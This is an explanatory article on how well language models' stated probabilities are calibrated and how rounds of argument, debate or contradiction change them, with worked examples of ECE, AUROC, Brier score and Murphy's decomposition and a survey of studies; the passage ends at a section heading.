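# Calibration of probabilities stated by language models, and how it changes over rounds of argument

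## Stated probabilities, calibration and rounds of argument

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and then state the probability that its answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model whether Venice or Toronto is further north. The model answers Venice and, when asked how sure it is, says 90%. The person objects that Toronto has long, snowy winters while Venice is mild. The model keeps its answer but lowers the probability to 70%.

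Venice does lie further north, by nearly two degrees of latitude, so the probability moved the wrong way. But this tells us very little about the model, because snowy winters are a fair reason for doubt and a single 70% is compatible with either outcome. We need many questions to tell whether the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the claims are true, and whether objections like this one make them better or worse.

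### How researchers elicit a probability

A model's stated probability, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is the number it writes out. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a level of confidence, either a figure such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". Later models do this on request, so researchers now mostly prompt for it instead of training models to do it.

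Researchers ask models for probabilities in many different ways. Some of the prompts in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) request a best guess and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in a single reply. Others request the answer first and the probability in a second message. Another variant requests several guesses with a probability for each, so that the model has already written out the rival answers when it states its probabilities.

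A prompt can also ask for a phrase, from "Almost certain" down to "Almost no chance", which researchers then have to convert into a number. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways, using either a survey of what probability 123 people attach to each phrase or how often answers with that phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses a prompt that gives a range beside each phrase, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely".

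When a model states a percentage after its answer, the percentage applies to its current answer, which may change during an argument. If the model in the example had switched to Toronto and written "70%", its stated confidence would have looked similar, but with only two options, the probability of Venice would have fallen from 90% to 30%. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoid this problem by tracking the probability of the option the model chose first, whether or not the model keeps it. This conversion isn't possible for an open-ended question, because 70% on a new answer leaves 30% for all other answers, and the old answer's share of that is unknown.

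When a question asks about a yes/no event, the claim stays the same from one round to the next. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people forecast future events. Choosing between two fixed statements works much the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a judge picks the statement that seems correct and gives a confidence from 0 to 100 before any argument begins.

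In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), each model in a debate makes a private bet after every speech. It writes down an amount from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning, which the prompt tells it to think of as dollars, and explains its reasons. The opponent sees neither the bet nor the reasons, which removes an incentive to bluff. The bet is about winning the debate, not whether the motion is true. A skilled debater with a weak opponent could reasonably put 80% on winning a case that it considers 30% likely to be true.

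### Other numbers that go by the name of confidence

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output layer gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this mean as one of its measures of confidence.

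Lin and colleagues object that token probability measures uncertainty about wording, not about the claim. For example, a model may split the probability among "Venice", "It is Venice" and "The Italian one", although all three make the same claim. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. A model may still favour the letter A whichever option it labels, so Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, repeat each question with the options rotated through the positions and combine the results.

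P(True) falls between a stated probability and a token probability. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true (A) or false (B), and records the probability the model assigns to the letter A. This is a token probability, but the token stands for a judgment about whether the answer is true.

The stated probability is also made of tokens, so it can be confused with a token probability. A model may write "90%" when its output layer gave that figure a probability of only 0.4 and spread the rest over 85%, 95% and others. Here 90% is the stated probability and 0.4 is the token probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this difference by reading the probability of every percentage from 0 to 100. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a model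 learns from training how people express confidence, but not how often confident people are correct. They work for a company that promotes a rival kind of model, and I would not rely on their larger conclusions. But they seem right on the narrower point that nothing in how a model produces the number guarantees that it matches a frequency.

Another approach is to ignore the model's stated probability and ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in the output. If 14 of 20 replies name Venice, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, compute confidence this way, as the fraction of samples that match a given answer. Sampling 20 replies takes more computation than asking once, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the confidence in the wrong answer is 1.0.

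*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated percentages and worded hedges on the same questions. This is a useful precaution because, as Tran (2026) warns in *Not One Belief*, two papers that calibrate different measures and call both of them "confidence" do not report comparable numbers. Some numbers also come from a different model, which further complicates comparison. For example, He and colleagues have a separate "judge" model read the reasoning and assign a score between 0 and 1.

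Many of these papers call the number they study a "belief." He et al. use the word loosely for what a model's output expresses, and leave aside whether models hold beliefs the way humans do. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), an analysis of group discussion, "belief" is a quantity in a mathematical model and is not elicited. Unless a work defines it otherwise, a model's "belief" is best understood as the elicited number, with no claim about inner states.

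### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 answers a probability of 70%, about 140 of them will be right, and the same match will hold at every other probability it states. The roughly 60 wrong answers are consistent with good calibration. If all 200 were right, the stated 70% would be too low.

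A model is overconfident if its stated probabilities are, on average, higher than its accuracy. A model that answers 50 questions with a mean stated probability of 90% and gets 30 right has an accuracy of 60%, so its overconfidence gap is 30 percentage points. A model can have a gap of zero even when its individual probabilities are badly misleading. Suppose it states 100% on half of its answers, of which only half are right, and 50% on the other half, all of which are right. Its mean stated probability and its accuracy are both 75%.

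Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low they are overall. If a model states 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one, anybody who noticed the pattern could sort the answers perfectly. The model can still be badly overconfident. If half its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points above its accuracy. Tian and colleagues give the opposite case in a footnote, where a system guesses at random on two-option questions and always states 50%. That system is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

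### Five settings in which a probability changes

A round is one exchange after which the model may restate its probability. How much the probability should change depends on the information the exchange gives the model.

When a model only reasons further, the only new information is the text it has just written. This can still justify a large change in its stated probability, because the model may work out a consequence it had missed. For example, it might put 60% on the claim that 391 is a prime number, then try a few divisors, find that 17 × 23 = 391, and drop to zero. A study by He and colleagues examines this setting by comparing the very start of a model's output, which they call the prior, with the very end, which they call the posterior. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities.

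New evidence is information about the matter itself. In an example from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), it has probably rained because the ground is wet and passers-by hold umbrellas, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Evidence can also accumulate over many rounds. Samanta and colleagues show models one coin flip after another, a task modelled on an old psychology experiment with poker chips drawn from bags. Zhang and colleagues have models guess a city from a growing list of clues (in Asia, inland, tropical, in the south-east of the continent). As a control, they replace a clue with a placebo, an exchange that asks whether this is a valid hint and answers yes. The placebo lengthens the conversation without adding information, so any rise in the stated probability comes from something other than evidence.

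A contradiction or piece of advice gives the model someone else's opinion, sometimes without reasons. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) follow a model's answer with only "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" How much evidence such a message provides depends on the sender. It would be strong evidence from an expert who objects only to mistakes, but a script that sends it after every answer gives no information about which answers are wrong. The model cannot tell which kind of sender it is facing. Kumaran and colleagues remove this ambiguity. Their model picks one of two latitudes for the town of Ban Pa Sak, 16.8 or 25.3, and is then told that another model, which is right on 70% of such questions, chose the other one. The adviser is fictitious, but its stated reliability makes it possible to calculate what the new probability should be. Tran makes a different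 distinction, between the stance of a message ("that's wrong") and any replacement answer it contains.

Contradiction and new evidence can overlap. The remark about snowy winters, for example, was both a contradiction and a fact about Toronto. Jhang tests the distinction directly by presenting the same sentence either as something the model has learned or as something that "someone said".

Debate for an assigned side adds arguments from an opponent whose task is to win. It also adds the model's own speeches, which are not evidence of which side is right because the model wrote them to defend the side it was assigned. In the debates of Prasad and Nguyen, both models write their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. When a model bets after its rebuttal, it has seen both openings and its own rebuttal but not its opponent's. Only one side can win, so the two models'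 stated probabilities of winning should add up to roughly 100%, which can be checked without a verdict. A judge has no side to defend and weighs both cases. In a one-sided version called consultancy, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also uses, the judge questions a single adviser assigned to defend one of the statements.

In group discussion, no model has to defend a side. Each model sees the others' answers, usually with their reasons, and may change its own. In one prompt from *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), a model classifies a sentence as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a topic, reads another model's answer and reasoning, gives an updated answer, and then reports its confidence out of ten. Like many papers, the prompt still calls this a debate. How much new information the discussion adds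 depends on how different the models are, since five copies of one model may agree either because the answer is right or because they share a mistake.

### Better numbers or only different ones

In all of these settings, a model's stated probabilities can change without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones any better. Suppose a model states 90% for each of ten answers, six of which are right, and lowers each to 60% after a round of objections. The overconfidence gap falls from 30 points to zero, but all ten answers still have the same probability, so a reader can't tell which four are wrong. Subtracting 30 points from each probability, without any argument, would have produced the same uniform shift. If the six right answers had stayed at 90% while the four wrong ones fell to 20%, the round would have separated right answers from wrong ones, which is what argument is supposed to do.

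A model that lowers its stated probabilities by 30 points whenever someone objects can lose good calibration on easier questions. If it gets nine of ten questions right and states 90% for each, it is well calibrated. If it then keeps its answers but lowers each probability to 60% after an objection, it is underconfident by 30 points. The answers may also change, so Zhang and colleagues ask for calibration at every turn of a conversation, judged against the answer the model gives at that turn. If a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one and still states 90%, that probability is less accurate for the new answer than it was for the old one.

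## How to measure whether a round of argument improved calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% on every one and gets 70 right. It then goes through a round of argument and restates its probabilities. Consider three ways this could turn out:

- Case A: the model keeps its answers, so 70 are still right, and now states 70% on all of them.
- Case B: the model keeps its answers but states 90% on 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 60% on the other 40, of which 13 are right.
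- Case C: the model changes some answers, gets 77 right, and states 97% on all 100.

Each case scores better than round 1 on at least one common measure, but which case is best depends on the measure. Case A has the best expected calibration error, and Case B has the best Brier score. Case C has a worse log loss than round 1, even though the model gets seven more answers right.

### Distance between stated and observed

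A reliability curve shows calibration most directly. A researcher groups the answers by stated probability and plots each group's share of right answers against that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which many papers on language models cite for their measures, uses such curves. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Round 1 gives a single point, at 90% stated and 70% right. Case B gives one point slightly above the diagonal (90% stated, 95% right) and one far below it (60% stated, 32.5% right).

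The overconfidence gap reduces the curve to one number. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of answer $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ answers,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i .$$

The gap is +20 points in round 1, zero in Case A and +20 again in Case C. In Case B the mean stated probability is 78%, so the gap is +8 points. Two opposite errors partly cancel in that figure, because the 90s are too low and the 60s are much too high.

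Expected calibration error (ECE) stops such errors from cancelling by taking the size of each group's error before averaging. If group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, a mean stated probability $\bar p_k$ and a share $f_k$ that is right,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert f_k - \bar p_k\rvert .$$

In Case B, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.14. ECE is the average vertical distance between the points on the reliability curve and the diagonal, with each point weighted by the number of answers it represents.

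Case A has an ECE of zero. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can always reach zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher stated probability, with a tie counting as half:

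$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{right answers} \times \text{wrong answers}} .$$

Case B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher probability in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them. Another 522 pairs are tied, either at 90% or at 60%, and each tie counts as half, which adds 261. The total is 1,800 out of 2,100, so AUROC is about 0.86. Every pair is tied in round 1, Case A and Case C, so AUROC there is 0.5, the same as guessing.

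AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so it doesn't change if 20 points are subtracted from all of them, or if they change in any other way that keeps the order and creates no new ties. This makes it a good test for a uniform shift, which changes the gap but not AUROC. Because AUROC doesn't measure how high or low the probabilities are overall, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports it together with ECE and the Brier score.

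### Scores for which the honest number is best

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

In round 1, the model stated 90% on every question, so each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes 0.81, which averages to 0.25. A model that stated 50% on every question would get the same score.

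The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would learn to play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought would happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to, and squared error has this property. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is $q$ and the model states $p$. The expected score is

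$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, so the model gets its best expected score by stating $p = q$, which makes the first term zero. If the true chance is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% adds 0.04 to the expected score. According to Brier, a forecaster who tries to beat the system by writing only zeros and ones will not succeed.

Some sensible-looking scores reward overconfidence. If the score is the plain difference $\lvert p-o\rvert$ instead of its square, and a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the expected loss is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. A model would then minimize its expected loss by stating 100% for every claim that is more likely true than false.

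Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they actually believe. Propriety matters here mainly because moving a model's probabilities away from the true chances, whether through a prompt, a later correction or a round of debate, cannot improve the expected Brier score. Incentives matter less because most language models in these experiments gain nothing from a good score.

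Log loss is another strictly proper rule. It takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is $p_i$ for a right answer and $1-p_i$ for a wrong one:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Lower log loss is better, as with the Brier score, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more. A wrong answer at 90% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one at 97% adds 3.5.

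| | Right | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70 | +20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| Case A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Case B | 70 | +8 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.148 | 0.443 |
| Case C | 77 | +20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.217 | 0.830 |

Case C is better than round 1 by the Brier score but worse by log loss. It has fewer mistakes, 23 instead of 30, but the model stated 97% confidence in each of them. Both rules score the honest number best, but they can rank two sets of numbers that fall short of it differently. If a study reports only one rule, that choice partly determines its conclusion.

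Log loss also has a practical problem, because a single wrong answer stated at 100% makes it infinite, and language models often give such answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of test questions. It gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Researchers can keep log loss finite by capping the stated probability, which the Brier score doesn't require, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. A wrong answer stated at 100% scores 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

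### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the result in this form:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

If $P_k$ is a probability that the model states on $n_k$ answers, $f_k$ the share of those that are right, and $\bar o$ the share of all answers that are right, then

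$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2,$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar o)^2,$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar o\,(1-\bar o).$$

Despite its name, reliability is high when calibration is poor. It is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution is high when answers given different probabilities have very different success rates, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong.

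The split follows from the equation for honestly stated probabilities. Within one group, the average Brier score is $(P_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. The first part, averaged over the groups, is reliability. The second part is the variation in outcomes within a group, so its average is the overall variation (uncertainty) minus the variation between the groups' success rates (resolution).

Siegert also shows that each term is a difference between two Brier scores. The reliability term is how much the Brier score improves when we replace each of the model's stated probabilities with the success rate of its group. In Case B, every 90% becomes 95% and every 60% becomes 32.5%. The resulting score is the one the model would have had with the same discrimination and perfect calibration.

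| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Brier after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Case A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Case B | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| Case C | 0.040 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.177 |

In Case A, the round helped only by shifting the probabilities uniformly. All of the improvement is in reliability, and round 1 and Case A are identical after recalibration. In Case B, reliability hardly changes and nearly all of the improvement is in resolution. A uniform shift can't produce this, because the model gave every answer the same probability in round 1 and a uniform shift would leave them all equal. In Case C, reliability and resolution don't change, and the score falls only because the model gets more answers right.

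Raw Brier scores are hard to compare when accuracy differs. A model that is right 5% of the time and states 10% on everything scores 0.05, a third of Case B's score (lower is better), but it's useless. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a model that could barely answer questions in Chinese got a good Brier score because it had low confidence in its mostly wrong answers. ECE can mislead when accuracy is high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence looks well calibrated on an easy test because almost all the answers are right.

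One remedy is a skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of someone who states the overall accuracy as the probability for every question. That reference score equals the uncertainty term, so the skill score is 1 − Brier/uncertainty. It is −0.19 in round 1, 0 in Case A, 0.30 in Case B and −0.23 in Case C. Case C is slightly worse than round 1 by this measure because its 20-point overconfidence is larger relative to its uncertainty term. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper, though the gain from misstating probabilities under this one disappears as the number of forecasts grows. The skill score is positive only when resolution exceeds reliability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this as the minimum for a useful forecast, and only Case B meets it.

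The split also changes which kind of confidence looks better in real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared kinds of confidence on 842 questions, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. To measure stated confidence, they had the model pick one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and turned the labels into calibrated probabilities. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers, so it looked better. But its resolution was only 0.032, against 0.064 for agreement, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate, much as in Case A.

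For stated confidence, the three terms that Ghosh and colleagues report add up to about 0.172, not 0.171. Siegert explains that such mismatches arise because Murphy's formula assumes that all answers in a group have the same stated probability. When researchers put nearby values in one bin, the three terms don't account for the variation inside it. The difference here is too small to matter, but it can be larger with wide bins.

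### What goes wrong with ECE

The way answers are grouped into bins can decide the ECE result. Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Suppose a model states 90% on 50 answers, all of them right, and 100% on another 50, of which 40 are right. If the top bin runs from 90% to 100% inclusive, it contains all 100 answers, with a mean stated probability of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, so ECE is 0.05. If 90% belongs to the bin below, the two groups are scored separately and ECE is 0.15. Both conventions are reasonable, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which one the researchers used.

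Language models make this worse because they use little of the scale. The six main models in Dai and Wang's study used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and the three most common accounted for 78% to 92% of replies. Of 15,000 percentages that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Most bins are therefore empty or nearly empty, and the result depends on where the bin edges fall relative to 90, 95 and 100.

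Changing the number of bins doesn't always affect ECE much. *Beyond the Final Layer* recalculated ECE with 5 to 25 bins, and with 10 or more, ECE for Meta's LLaMA-3 in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. This may be because when every group is overconfident, ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, however the bins are drawn. Binning matters most when some groups are overconfident and others underconfident, as in Case B. This pattern is likely after a round that changed some probabilities but not others.

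Small samples push ECE upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model will not always get exactly 7 of 10 right when it states 70%, and ECE counts every chance deviation as error, whether above or below the stated value. *V-ECE* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate calibration error on held-out data, meaning answers not used to draw the curve. The effect is large at the sample sizes common in debate experiments. If a perfectly calibrated model states ten values, from 50% to 95% in steps of five, on ten questions each, its ECE will be about 0.10 on average. With a hundred questions per value, it would be about 0.03.

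This biases ECE against a model that starts to use more varied probabilities, which is the change one hopes to see. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 70% on all 100 questions, chance alone would produce an expected ECE of about 0.04. If an argument then led it to use ten different values, all perfectly calibrated, the expected ECE would more than double. Chance has the opposite effect on resolution, making it look better, because small groups differ in their success rates by luck. If a model never states the same number twice, every group contains one answer, and resolution reaches its maximum however bad the numbers are.

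Some of these problems have partial fixes. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. It recommends ECEsweep, which adds bins while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for language models. But when two thirds of the answers are at exactly 100%, bins with equal numbers of answers have to separate answers with identical probabilities. The method also assumes that accuracy rises with stated probability, and a persuasive opponent could make that false. With so few distinct values, it is usually simpler to group answers by the exact number the model wrote, as in the three cases, and merge only the rare ones.

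The most serious problem with ECE is that it is not proper, and more careful binning can't fix this. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes. In Case B, giving all 100 answers the average probability of 78% would lower ECE from 0.14 to 0.08, but it would discard everything the model had learned about which answers were doubtful, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.148 to 0.216. Selecting a debate format or training a model by ECE alone therefore favours giving every answer a similar, uninformative probability.

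Hartline and colleagues offer a replacement that is proper. It cuts the scale at a random point, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, divides by $N^2$ and averages over all possible cuts. It gives 0.04 for round 1, 0 for Case A, 0.008 for Case B and 0.04 for Case C. Like ECE, it measures only calibration, so Case A scores better than Case B, and it would have to be reported with a measure of discrimination.

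### When the answer changes between rounds

Comparing two rounds is straightforward if the model gives the same answers in both. If it changes an answer, the probabilities before and after are about different claims, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of situations.

Zhang and colleagues, who want models to be calibrated at every turn, calculate ECE separately for each turn and call the result ECE@T. They also calculate a single ECE over all turns pooled together, which can mislead. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the ECE of stated confidence was 43.6% at the first turn and 58.2% after a persuasive message, but the pooled value was 39.4%, lower than both. This may be partly because the pool also includes later turns. Pooling can also cancel errors, since overconfidence at one turn offsets underconfidence at another when both fall in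 the same bin.

Even when computed for each turn, ECE doesn't show whether the stated probabilities changed or only the answers did. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many right answers became wrong. In Case C, the model could have reached 77 right answers by correcting seven mistakes and losing nothing, or by correcting 25 and changing 18 right answers to wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues counted such changes in Llama 3.1, measuring confidence by token probability. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose after a persuasive message, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

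AUROC can fall even when accuracy and the Brier score improve. Suppose another round follows Case B, and the model corrects all 27 wrong answers it had at 60% and raises its confidence in them to 90%. It now has 97 right answers, and its Brier score improves from 0.148 to about 0.054. But AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.43, because the three remaining mistakes are all at 90% while 13 right answers are still at 60%.

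The alternative is to follow the model's first answer through every round, as Kumaran and colleagues do. With two options, the Brier score is the same either way, because 70% on Toronto is 30% on Venice and gives the same squared error, but the score splits into its components differently. Suppose the questions in Case C have two options each, and the model corrected seven mistakes and lost no right answers. Judged by its current answers, the model became more accurate but no better at discriminating right answers from wrong ones. Judged by its first answers, it lowered its probability for seven wrong answers from 90% to 3%. Accuracy is then fixed at 70%, resolution rises from zero to 0.037, and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Both descriptions are correct, but the first counts the improvement as better answers and the second counts it as recognition of errors. If a study doesn't say which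 answer it followed, readers can't tell how to interpret its AUROC.

With more than two options, it is best to ask for a probability on each of them in every round. Brier's original formula, which was designed for such forecasts, adds up the squared errors over all the options, so the score doesn't depend on which option the model names as its answer. The original score runs from 0 to 2, and with two options it is exactly twice the figure that most papers now report. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the best constant forecast scored 0.42. On today's scale that is 0.21, the same score as in Case A.

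### What a study of rounds should report

For every round, a study should include a table of how many answers received each stated probability and how many of those were right. The table is short because models use few distinct values, and readers can calculate every measure above from it, with any bins they like. Dai and Wang also advise looking at the distribution before interpreting any calibration measure. They found that models separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, so the scale should stay the same from round to round. The most useful summary measures are accuracy, the overconfidence gap, AUROC and the Brier score with its three terms. ECE adds little to these, but it makes comparison with older papers easier.

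If answers can change during the argument, the study should also report how many went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, with the mean stated probability of each group before and after.

To separate a real improvement from a uniform shift, researchers can recalibrate the round 1 probabilities without any argument and check whether the later round still does better. The correction can be as simple as subtracting the average gap or fitting a curve, as in Platt scaling. Researchers have to estimate it on different questions from those used in the comparison, or it will fit chance patterns in those questions. By this test, Case A shows no gain and Case B shows a large one.

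Researchers should make a paired comparison by calculating the change on each question and then averaging the changes. Questions differ so much in difficulty that a comparison between different sets would mostly reflect which questions were in each set. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in his forecasting results to question difficulty. He estimates the uncertainty of each difference by randomly resampling the same questions thousands of times. In Case A, the paired improvement of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.018, so 100 questions are barely enough to detect it. In Case C, the improvement is 0.033, and the standard error is about 0.022 even if the model lost no right answers, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

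Some of the change in probabilities would occur even without an argument. When Murphy ran his system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas.com would adopt the name "Gulf of America", the standard deviation of its probabilities was 0.20. A study therefore needs a control group in which the researcher asks the same questions again without an argument. All of these measures compare probabilities with outcomes. Testing whether a single change was the right size for the evidence requires Bayes' rule and the martingale property instead, and a model can pass either kind of test while failing the other.

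## How well calibrated models are before any argument

Language models usually state probabilities that are too high when asked a question once, without any argument. In a 2026 study of eleven models, the average stated probability was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were very overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the nine-point gap is the average across both. The best recent models are nearly well calibrated on some tests, and a few are underconfident.

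### The first studies

The earliest results looked encouraging, partly because they measured the probabilities models assign to tokens rather than the probabilities they state. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions, using the token probability of each option's letter. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration worse. Models trained further on human feedback (people's judgments of which replies are better) also looked poorly calibrated, though a single adjustment applied to all the token probabilities corrected much of the error.

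Lin and colleagues measured stated probabilities, but only after training GPT-3 to produce them. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, labelled each with how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right, and then tested the model on new types. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model did better than stating the same probability every time, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division it did no better, scoring 0.155 against 0.153.

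A year later, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback could state useful probabilities without special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for probabilities estimated from how often ten sampled answers agreed. The researchers used these estimates because many companies did not reveal token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly show that stated probabilities are better calibrated than token probabilities. On science-exam questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities were only slightly better than the estimates (0.201 against 0.219), and Claude 1's were worse (0.265 against 0.216). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.350. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut this to 0.198.

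Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models on eight sets of questions. Most stated probabilities were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Discrimination was weak even in GPT-4, whose average AUROC was 0.63 (0.5 is chance).

Better prompts lowered ECE but did little to improve discrimination. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work through school maths problems step by step, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its stated probabilities could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Comparing five sampled answers separated them better, giving GPT-3.5 an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.56 for a probability stated once after step-by-step reasoning.

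Small models still mostly state probabilities near the top of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per maths question from three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated probability below 50%, and the probabilities given for wrong answers clustered at high values too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

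Poor calibration may come partly from how a model reports its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that carries stated confidence.

### The hard-easy effect

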